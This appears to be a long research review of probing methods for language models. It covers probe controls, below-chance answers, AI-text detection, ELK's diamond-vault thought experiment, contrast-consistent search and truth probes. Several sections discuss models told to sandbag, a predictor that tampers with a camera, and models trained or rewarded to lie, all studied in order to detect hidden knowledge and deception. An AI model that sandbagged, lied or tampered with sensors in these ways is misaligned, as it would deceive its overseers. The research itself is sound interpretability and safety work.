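John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the random-label control in 2019. They give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word recurs, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as it performs the real task, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

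Using different questions for training and testing limits memorisation, but the same company or record label can be the right answer in both sets, so a probe could learn which names are often right. Testing on answers that did not appear in training would rule this out. This can be a severe test, as Zhang and colleagues found when their probe's performance fell sharply. In *Inside-Out*, recurring answers probably do not explain the gap on marriage questions, since the same spouse will rarely be the answer twice.

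Text-only baselines matter because in many tests, the wording of an answer reveals whether it is correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations, without showing it the question. The classifier distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3.

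One of the largest multiple-choice gaps that Park and colleagues reported was on TruthfulQA, where their probes scored 76% for Llama 3.1 8B and 80% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Namjoo and colleagues cite a language model that learned to answer a version of TruthfulQA from the options alone and reached 83%. The versions differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but patterns in the options alone might account for much of the gap.

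The logic probe of Villuri and colleagues passes this test by a wider margin. Its AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of how many words the conclusion shared with the premises and 0.642 for a general-purpose text encoder.

*Inside-Out* needs a text-only baseline too. In the probe's training data, every correct answer matched the dataset's wording, while the incorrect answers were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to make text less orderly. The probe may have learned to recognise the dataset's style of naming. This would most affect the result about answers the models never gave, because the researchers added those correct answers by hand, always in the dataset's style. Style could help the probe pick out one name from 200 plausible ones, though it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

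Interventions are harder to interpret than they look. Park and colleagues used their two probes, one for the correct option and one for the model's choice, to change the model's answers. They altered the model's state just enough for the second probe's scores to match those the first had given. Doing this at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the first probe's accuracy.

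However, this method writes the first probe's prediction into the part of the state that controls the answer. If the researchers had trained that probe on wrong answers, the model would presumably have followed it just as well. The experiment therefore shows that they found a way to control the model's choice, but not that the model was using, or could have used, the information about the correct option. The effect was also smaller for Qwen, whose accuracy on the same test rose from 58.8% to 64.1%. Changing only one layer raised it to 60.6%, and when Qwen answered in its own words, a one-layer change raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%.

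### A trained probe against an untrained readout

A probe learns from thousands of labelled answers, whereas the model usually answers without any examples. This difference is fair if the claim is only that the internal states contain the information. The labels then help the researcher find it, provided that the probe is too simple to solve the task itself. But researchers often want to claim that the model knows something its outputs cannot show. To test that, they should give the model the same labelled answers before comparing its outputs with the probe's.

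Liu and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct answers. The fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7% on BoolQ. The original model may still have had information that its outputs didn't show, because fine-tuning could have taught it to use that information. But on SciQ and CREAK, training the outputs on labelled answers improved on the original model at least as much as the probe did.

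For yes/no questions, a fitted threshold is a much simpler form of help. It would not change *K*, because it leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. The bias that matters for *K* is the model's preference for particular names. "Volvo Buses" is a rare phrase, and it might move up the list if its probability were divided by its probability without the question, as Holtzman and colleagues did for multiple choice. Gekhman and colleagues report neither this correction nor a classifier trained on their three output scores together.

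Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) score may also understate what the outputs contain. They used one prompt per model, asking it to reply with the letter A for "correct" or B for "incorrect". Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters like these can spoil a model's ranking, so a different prompt might have narrowed the gap.

The 40% figure could also be too low, because a linear probe is among the simplest internal scores and a better one might find more. The figure is the difference between one internal score and the best of three output scores, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on hidden knowledge.

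Probes trained with labels can also fail. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods did not give a reliable measure of truth that carried over to new settings. In some settings, the probes did worse than asking the model directly.

### Why the gap is large for facts and small for logic

The probe's lead over the margin was much smaller in yes/no verification of logical arguments. Calculated the same way as the 40% for facts, it was about 9% for a very small model and under 1% for one with 8 billion parameters. Model size does not explain the difference, since the models in *Inside-Out* have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

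The logic gap is small partly because neither *K* nor AUC can exceed 1, and it is not so small relative to the room for improvement. The 8B model's margin already ranked 98% of pairs correctly, so a probe could gain at most 0.02, and it gained about 40% of that. For the smallest model, the probe removed about two-thirds of the ranking errors. The factual questions left more room, since an average improvement of 40% is possible only if the best output scores typically had a *K* of roughly 0.7 or less.

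The answer format accounts for another part. A logic question puts the conclusion in the prompt and asks for one of two words, whereas a factual question requires the model to produce a name, so its preferences among thousands of names can interfere with its answer. P(True) turns the factual question into a verification task, and it always did better than the two scores based on writing the answer. Using P(True) removed most of the gap for Llama, but a gap of 57% remained for Gemma, so format cannot explain all of it.

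Another difference is that the prompt contains everything needed to answer a logic question, whereas the answer to a factual question has to come from the model's memory. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a similar divide when they predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly. They trained one probe on the model's own states and others on different models' states for the same questions. Across all questions, the other models' states usually worked about as well, partly because two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of the factual questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own states worked about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

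These probes were applied to the model's states as it processed the question, before it had answered, so they show whether the model is likely to succeed, not which answer is right. They do suggest that a model's states hold some information about its memory that cannot be obtained from another model's states.

The gap between what a probe finds and what the model outputs may be wider for weakly stored facts. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the OLMo 2 models, whose public training data let them count how often each subject was mentioned. On multiple-choice questions about subjects that appeared exactly once, the 7B model answered 54% correctly, while its probe score was 84%. On common subjects, it answered 87% correctly and its probe score was 82%. Ye and colleagues warn that accuracy and probe scores are not directly comparable, but accuracy was much lower for rare subjects,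 while the probe score was about the same.

They also tested the probe on events from after the model's release, which the model could not have learned about. The 7B model's probe scores fell to 61–64%, as expected if the probe depends on stored facts. The researchers had kept only questions that the models consistently failed, which may also have lowered the scores. The 32B model answered 68% of the questions about rare subjects correctly, so larger models express more of what they have stored. The questions in *Inside-Out* are also obscure, judging by the 21% accuracy, and may depend on the same kind of weak memory.

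The two literatures use different baselines. Villuri and colleagues measured the margin between two ordinary words and checked how much a classifier could learn from the text alone. The factual experiments use a weaker verification prompt and have no text-only baseline. Running those controls on the candidate answers from *Inside-Out* would show how much of the 40% gap is specific to the models' internal states. Some of the gap is probably real, because the answers that the models never gave are the hardest part to explain otherwise.

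## What does it mean when a model's answers run below chance?

Some models do worse than chance because they give higher margins to wrong items than to right ones, so reversing the ranking would improve it. A constant bias cannot cause this. A ranking reliably below chance shows that the model responds to something connected with the correct answer, though it may not know that answer.

### Why a threshold cannot reverse a ranking

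A constant bias leaves the order of the margins unchanged (see Section 1), so it can drag accuracy down to 50% without affecting the AUC. Laubrock calculates sensitivity from the AUC, which makes it equally immune to a constant:

*d'* = √2 × *z*(AUC)

An AUC below 0.5 gives a negative *d'*. At a *d'* of −1, a randomly chosen item whose correct answer is "no" has a higher margin than a randomly chosen item whose correct answer is "yes" 76% of the time. If the confidence interval excludes zero, something in the items must be shifting the margins in the wrong direction. This happened when a Qwen model had to answer with arbitrary letters.

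Yes/no answers are weaker evidence than margins here, because an extreme threshold can push accuracy a little below chance when the margins are more spread out for one correct answer than for the other, but it cannot push the AUC below 0.5. Suppose the margins average 0.5 with a spread of 2 when "yes" is correct, and 0 with a spread of 1 when "no" is correct. The AUC is 0.59, slightly better than chance. But a model with its threshold at −2 would say "yes" to 89% of the questions where "yes" is correct and 98% of those where "no" is correct, and its accuracy would be 46%.

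Clinicians use scores below chance to catch people who pretend to have lost their memory. On a test with two options, someone who remembers nothing gets about half the answers right. Someone who gets far fewer right must have recognised the correct answers in order to avoid them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three small language models with ten-option exam questions. When told to underperform, none of the models fell below the chance rate of 10% in any subject. Llama 3 8B mostly chose options E and F, wherever the correct answer was. When told to pick the least likely answer instead, Qwen 2.5 7B scored as low as 2.4%.

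The clinical inference holds only if the person has no other reason to prefer the wrong option. Someone with a mistaken rule, such as "the longer answer is always the right one", can also score below chance without recognising any correct answer. Language models learn many such rules from text, and Laubrock's study shows how hard it can be to tell a mistaken rule from knowledge that goes unused.

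### Human or AI?

Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. There were three collections:

- **Chats:** 300 messages cut to their first 25 words, 61 by students and 239 by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the AI messages imitated a particular student's style.
- **News:** 103 segments from 14 articles, 38 of them by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4.
- **Textbooks:** 119 chapter summaries from textbooks, each paired with one by ChatGPT.

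Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions judged every text. The margin was the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options. A positive *d'* means that AI texts got higher margins for "KI" than human texts did. Each arrow below runs from the base model to its post-trained version, with the same plain prompt:

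| *d'* | Chats | News | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers: Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
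| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |

(The last value is uncertain, because the two answer words together held only about 30% of the probability.)

The probes separated the texts well in every case, but the models' answers almost never did. Post-training lowered *d'* by an average of 0.34 (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and the average fell in all six model families. Across three prompt wordings, the mean drop was 0.29. Individual comparisons were much less stable, and only 8 of the 18 showed a decrease with every wording.

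Laubrock describes this as a loss of sensitivity, which fits Gemma 3 12B on the textbooks. But the base models had little sensitivity to begin with, as their *d'* values average only +0.09. In 11 of the 18 comparisons, post-training moved *d'* further from zero, usually in the negative direction. The margins of those models became more closely related to who wrote the text, but usually with the wrong sign.

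A user would seldom notice the reversed ranking, because a badly placed threshold hid it. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Correcting the threshold would lower accuracy. A model with a *d'* of −1.01 that always answers "human" scores 50% on a balanced test, but with a neutral threshold it would score about 31%.

The two faults also appeared separately in a pilot with four commercial models. All four, including the two that had written the AI chats, labelled at most 16% of those chats as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, so it could tell the texts apart but set its threshold badly. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the prompt, which means it ranked the texts backwards.

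Current models may no longer have this problem, at least on longer texts. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge whether texts, mostly 150–300 words long, were written by a human or an AI. Models from 2026 averaged 93.7% accuracy, and those from 2023–24 averaged 52.0%. The older models labelled about 17% of AI texts and 13% of human texts as AI-written. They usually answered "human" and barely distinguished the two kinds of text, but on average they did not label human texts as AI-written more often than AI texts.

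### The lens model

Laubrock uses the psychologist Egon Brunswik's 1956 framework to describe where a judgement goes wrong. A judge cannot directly observe who wrote a text and has to rely on cues such as word length. A cue's validity is how closely it is related to the truth, and its utilization is how strongly it affects the judgement. A judge can fail because no cue is valid, or because the judge ignores valid cues or uses them with the wrong sign.

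Laubrock divides the judge's side into two steps, or lenses, because a language model's internal states can be inspected. In the first, encoding, the cues shape the internal states, which probes then measure. In the second, readout, those states produce the answer.

An equation separates the sources of success and failure:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The correlation between judgement and truth is *r*ₐ. *R*ₑ measures how well the cues together predict the truth, and *R*ₛ measures how well they predict the judgements. *G* is the correlation between those two predictions, so it shows how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that best predicts the truth. *C* covers any agreement that the listed cues don't explain. A negative *G* makes the first term negative, no matter how valid the cues are or how consistent the judge is.

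For the chats, Laubrock used 34 text properties, which gave an *R*ₑ of .56. *G* was between −.49 and −.61 for the post-trained Gemma and Qwen models and for Apertus after its first stage of post-training. These models were more likely to label text as AI-written if it had more long words, adjectives and nouns, but in these chats the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI did. OLMo 2 had a *G* of +.37, and its answers on the chats were slightly above chance.

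Laubrock suggests that the models learned an outdated stereotype of AI text as formal and elaborate. Current models that imitate a group chat no longer write like that. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Qwen3 already weighted the cues the wrong way before post-training (−.53).

### When the model is told how many texts are AI

If the reversal came from bias, changing the bias should affect it. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt giving the share of AI texts in the study as 20%, 50% or 80%. The sentence gives no information about any particular text, so in signal detection theory it should move the threshold but not the ranking. On average, going from 20% to 80% moved the threshold (*c*) by 1.19 and changed sensitivity (*d'*) by 0.14, with no consistent direction for *d'*. This separated the two about as well as other ways of moving a model's threshold, and the bias had little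 to do with the order of the texts.

The same test shows how much weight the models give to stated odds. At 20%, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, every margin should rise by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

in natural-log units, or nats. The base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats. Five of the six post-trained models overshot, with shifts of 3.67 to 10.93, while OLMo 3 stayed at 1.21. The ideal shift multiplies the odds by 16. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B multiplied them by about 56,000.

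Some of the overshoot occurs because post-trained models produce more extreme margins in general. Relative to how much each model's margins vary between texts, the shift grew in five of the six families, but by less. Wording also had a large effect. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B moved by 5.61 nats instead of 10.65 when the sentence named the human share first.

In the base models, the shift was nearly the same for every text, as a constant should be. After post-training, it varied considerably between texts. Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model treats the sentence less as background and more as a hint about the expected answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a similar change when a user states an opinion. Post-training left the components that retrieve the answer almost unchanged, but more than doubled the average effect of the ten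 strongest early attention components that carry the user's opinion.

### Stitching and patching

Laubrock combined parts of base and post-trained models to find where post-training has its effect. The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus released copies from several stages of post-training. On the textbook summaries, *d'* fell during the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from +0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus, then stayed about the same in later stages.

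Model stitching takes the lower layers from one copy of a model and the upper layers from the other, and passes the internal states between them unchanged. This works because both copies started from the same weights. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, *d'* was +0.59. With the arrangement reversed, it was −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing just the first 6 layers of the base model with fine-tuned ones lowered *d'* to −0.48. The upper layers did not decide the result, as they would have if fine-tuning had changed only the last steps before the answer.

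Both Apertus figures lie outside the range of the two original models, which limits what stitching can establish. Placing only the first fine-tuned layer under 31 base layers raised *d'* to +0.73. The stitched models showed no such anomalies on a control task about general facts, but the answers there were far from chance and harder to disturb. Stitching shows that weights in the early layers can produce the change, but not that the reversal happens there.

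Activation patching is more selective. Laubrock ran both copies of a model on the same prompt and replaced one copy's states with the other's, at one layer and only at chosen positions. At layer 16, halfway through Apertus, the results were clear:

| States replaced with the other copy's | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | +0.43 |
| At the text being judged | −0.11 | +0.43 |
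| At the question and answer cue after the text | +0.41 | −0.42 |

OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at this layer. By the middle of the network, the effect of fine-tuning was in the states that follow the text, where the model gathers information for its answer. The states of the text itself carried part of the difference up to layer 12 in Apertus, but none at any layer in OLMo 2. Replacing the text's states at layer 16 cannot test whether they mattered earlier, because the later positions have already drawn on the text by then.

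Probe results were consistent with this. A probe fitted to a base model's states at the text worked almost as well on the post-trained version, but at the last position its performance dropped sharply in the upper layers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found similar stability in how Llama 3.1 8B represents truth. A direction taken from the base model could flip true/false answers in the post-trained versions about as effectively as one taken from those versions.

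A network can also respond to a property in the opposite direction from the one a detector suggests. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed vectors that point from examples without a trait to examples with it. Adding such a vector to a model's states should strengthen the trait, but adding one in Qwen 2.5 14B consistently weakened wealth-seeking, even though the vector separated examples of that trait with an AUC of 0.97. They found three vectors with reversed effects for each of 15 combinations of model and trait, but they were searching for such vectors, so the number doesn't show how common they are. Reversing the vectors that their method flagged improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments.

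Laubrock's steering results add less evidence. In 6 of 17 authorship tests, pushing the final position towards "AI" made the answer "human" more likely, and had a larger effect than most control directions did. But the direction used was the average difference between AI and human texts at the position that produces the answer. If AI texts already get lower margins for "KI" (German for "AI"), pushing along that direction must lower the margin too.

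### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on the negated statements from Section 1 ("The city of Bokaro is not in China"), which come from public data. The models judged 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. Probes reached or nearly reached the maximum *d'* of 4.54 in every model. The answers did not:

| *d'* of the answers | Base model | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
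| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

(The Gemma base models put little of their probability on "True" or "False", so their figures are less certain.)

The probe does not establish Laubrock's conclusion that the base models had combined the fact with the negation but that some did not use the result. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city is not in the country named. A probe trained on these statements can succeed by detecting whether the city and country match and giving the opposite answer, even if the model has ignored "not".

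Another of Laubrock's tests suggests that the base models largely ignored the negation. A probe fitted to ordinary statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") ranked the negated ones backwards, with a *d'* of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. In the fine-tuned models, it ranked them correctly (+0.69 and +3.05). The negative *d'* of the Apertus base model's answers may therefore come from an unfinished computation, in which the model retrieved Bokaro's location but did not apply the negation.

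Patching results fit this reading for OLMo 2. Laubrock replaced the base model's layer-12 states for the statement alone with those of the fine-tuned model, which transferred 82% of the improvement. The patch still transferred 75% when the statement came before the question, where the statement's states could not depend on the question. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, which corresponds to the first lens. In Apertus, patching the statement's states transferred at most 23% of the improvement, and most of the improvement first appeared in the states after the statement.

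On a third task, judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, post-training changed the answers without consistently improving them. Probes had a *d'* of 2.5 to 3.0, while no model's answers exceeded 0.86. Base models tended to judge positive reviews genuine and negative ones fake. Post-training removed most of this bias in five of the six models, but only two of them improved noticeably.

The training data may explain the different outcomes. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and a sample of Apertus's, and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but none to judge whether a text was written by a person or an AI.

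### Two thousand labelled examples

A match between training data and results doesn't show that one caused the other, so Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model in five ways. Each version saw the same 20,000 conversations. Four of them also saw 1,994 questions about German news articles. Three asked who wrote the article, with labels that were correct, followed a stereotype (the more formal texts are AI), or were random. The fourth asked about the article's topic. These are the resulting values of *d'* for authorship, averaged over three runs:

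| Texts judged | No added questions | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the training source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| News | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbooks | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels taught the model to answer well on news and textbooks, including texts from AI models that had not contributed to its training, but made it answer worse than chance on the chats. Probes fitted to the fine-tuned models separated the chats about as well as before fine-tuning, so the models still contained the information needed to tell them apart.

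The answers ran below chance because AI news and AI chats differ from their human counterparts in different ways. Laubrock tested this explanation text by text. A probe fitted to news in the base model, before this training, ranked the chats backwards, with a *d'* of −0.44. Its scores for the 300 chats correlated at .68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but at only .04 with those of models trained on random labels. A classifier based on word frequencies in the same news articles reached a correlation of .32, and controlling for this classifier barely weakened the probe's relation to the answers. The training had apparently connected the answer to features that the base model already represented.

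The clearest evidence about what a negative *d'* can mean comes from models that applied a rule suited to news to texts where the same cues indicate the opposite answer. Nobody gave these models a false label, and nothing suggests that they were hiding the answer.

Laubrock has not identified what in ordinary post-training lowered *d'*. In the experiment, the version with no added questions stayed close to the base model on the three collections, whereas the developers' own fine-tuning, on about 940,000 conversations, had lowered OLMo 2's *d'* to around −0.5 on news and textbooks.

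### Does the model know who wrote the text?

Villuri and colleagues equate knowledge with what a linear probe can predict, and by that standard all six base models know who wrote the texts. But a classifier that only counts words did at least as well as the probes. It reached a *d'* of 1.73 on the chats, compared with a median of 1.35 for the probes, and was almost perfect on the other two collections. A probe on the averaged word vectors that enter the first layer, before the network has processed anything, reached 1.48 on the chats. The probes therefore may not have detected anything that the models computed.

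The link between the cues and the author also came from the labels that Laubrock gave the probes, and it held for only one kind of text. Probes fitted to the newspaper segments ranked the chats backwards, with a median *d'* of −0.46 in the Gemma models. These models seem to have no general representation of "an AI wrote this" that their answers could contradict, only representations of cues from which someone with labelled examples of the same kind of text could work out the author.

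The models did poorly partly because they lacked those examples. With 16 labelled texts in the prompt, *d'* on the chats rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests. Post-trained models still did worse than their base versions, so missing information about the cues doesn't explain the whole effect of post-training.

Negated statements are stronger evidence of knowledge because the prompt doesn't give Bokaro's location, so the model must have stored it. But the base models' reversed answers show only that they knew the geography, not that they knew the negated sentence was true.

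Other researchers can rerun the work on negated statements from public data, but not the work on authorship, because the students have not agreed to publication, the news texts are confidential and the textbook summaries are under copyright. The news segments come from only 14 articles, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

Reversing a model's answers can correct a negative *d'* on one kind of text but make the results worse on another. For the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, reversal would raise the AUC on the chats from 0.28 to 0.72 but lower it on the textbook summaries from 0.68 to 0.32. An evaluator needs labelled examples of each kind of text to know whether to reverse the answers, and could use the same examples to train a word-count classifier that does better.

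## Does a truth probe track the truth or something that usually goes with it?

Laubrock's authorship probes ranked chats backwards because they had learned their cues from news articles. Truth probes could fail in a similar way. In ordinary text, true statements are mostly the same ones that an honest model is about to make and that people expect to hear. A probe trained to pick out true statements may have learned any of these properties, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on ordinary text.

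### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. People choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. A plan that tampers with the camera also produces good footage, but to predict that footage accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

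To try to get at that information, the researchers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes that people understand, since nobody can label the others reliably.

Two different reporters would give the same answers in training, and so have the same training loss. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, which is when the reporter is needed. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

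Adding more scenes that people understand does not help. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a simulator that gets around this by using the state as a random number to choose between situations that would look the same to a person. Its answers then vary with the state but contain no information from the state about the diamond.

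### Three properties that coincide

A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and the same ambiguity applies to it. Consider two of the properties it might respond to, whether a statement is true and whether the model is about to assert it. Write each as +1 or −1, and suppose the probe's score is a weighted sum:

score = *a* · truth + *b* · assertion

When the model is honest, truth and assertion always agree, so true statements score *a* + *b* and false ones −(*a* + *b*). Any weights with a positive sum separate them perfectly, even if *a* is zero. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the scores are:

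| | Model is about to assert it | Model is about to deny it |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | +3 | −1 |
| False statement | +1 | −3 |

An honest model fills only the top left and bottom right cells, where the probe has an AUC of 1, while a model that always lies fills only the other two, where the AUC is 0. With all four cells, the evaluator can recover both weights. On average, true statements score 2 points higher than false ones, and asserted statements score 4 points higher than denied ones.

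The syllogism experiments use the same logic, with validity in place of truth and believability in place of assertion. If all the valid arguments had believable conclusions and all the invalid ones did not, a student could get full marks by accepting only the believable conclusions. Arguments that are valid but unbelievable, or invalid but believable, reveal this strategy. The table also shows a parallel with response bias. The true statement scores 2 points higher within each column, but assertion shifts the whole column, much as believability shifts a person's threshold for accepting a conclusion.

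Whether a statement matches what people expect is a third property, and including it doubles the table to eight cells. Few experiments fill all eight. The design also suggests a remedy, which is to train the probe on equal numbers of examples from each cell, so that neither assertion nor expectation helps it predict truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

An early attempt avoided human labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and records the model's internal states for both versions. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.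 It then trains a linear probe to assign each version a probability *p* of being true, by minimising the average of

loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second term is small when at least one of them is near zero, which discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate.

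Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. Adjusting the models' thresholds so that both answers were equally common raised their accuracy to 67.2%, so about half of CCS's advantage came from correcting for response bias. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This greatly reduced the accuracy of only one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%.

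Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any property *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe with *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h* makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so they tested this with film reviews. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS's accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly.

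A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", CCS predicted Alice's opinion and not the tone of the review. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but never stated her answer to the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and were accurate on other topics. These probes behaved like the human simulator. (For the opinions stated outright, Farquhar and colleagues note a duller possibility, that the probe detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.)

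They expect the problem to affect any method that looks for consistency, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) replaces the training in CCS with an exact calculation that performs about as well and does not vary between runs, because it has no random start. But it still relies on consistency, which alone cannot distinguish the truth from Alice's opinion.

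### Models trained to err on a cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created cases where the right answer and the model's output differ. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the sum treated as correct for Bob has a first digit that is one too high. They trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the right answer and the output coincide, and tested them on Bob prompts.

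The probes mostly followed the truth. To measure this, Mallen and colleagues used

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probe was trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. It reached an AUC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. CCS recovered 54% in the same test, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts, as its inventors had intended.

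These conditions favour a probe. The main experiments changed the models with a small set of added weights, which may have left the original knowledge intact. Retraining all the weights instead reduced the share that the best method recovered from 76% to 69% in the models compared. In Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the average share recovered across all methods from 63% to 41%.

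### When the probe reads the coming answer

Later experiments produced the opposite result. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the system prompt states a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The model should report this value truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Every trial assigns new letters to the two possible answers, so the letter the model is about to write does not reveal which answer it stands for.

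On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Training a probe on "truth" or on "prescribed answer" produces the same probe, because the labels are identical. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so for that probe

AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

The following figures are from the last layer, on rival trials:

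| Model | Lies to rivals | AUC for truth, probe trained on allies | AUC for truth, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, told to lie to rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same rewards, different training settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

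(The last model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the value was, so its answers were false about half the time.)

The second kind of probe found the true value without a mistake in the same states that gave an AUC of 0.006, a score that might suggest the model had learned to hide the truth. The probe could not have done this from the coming answer and the listener's role alone, because the true value equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and role produces that pattern. Other researchers have reported AUCs of about 0.37 for probes applied to models trained or prompted to deceive. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused those results, only that a score below chance is not enough to show that the truth is missing from the model's states.

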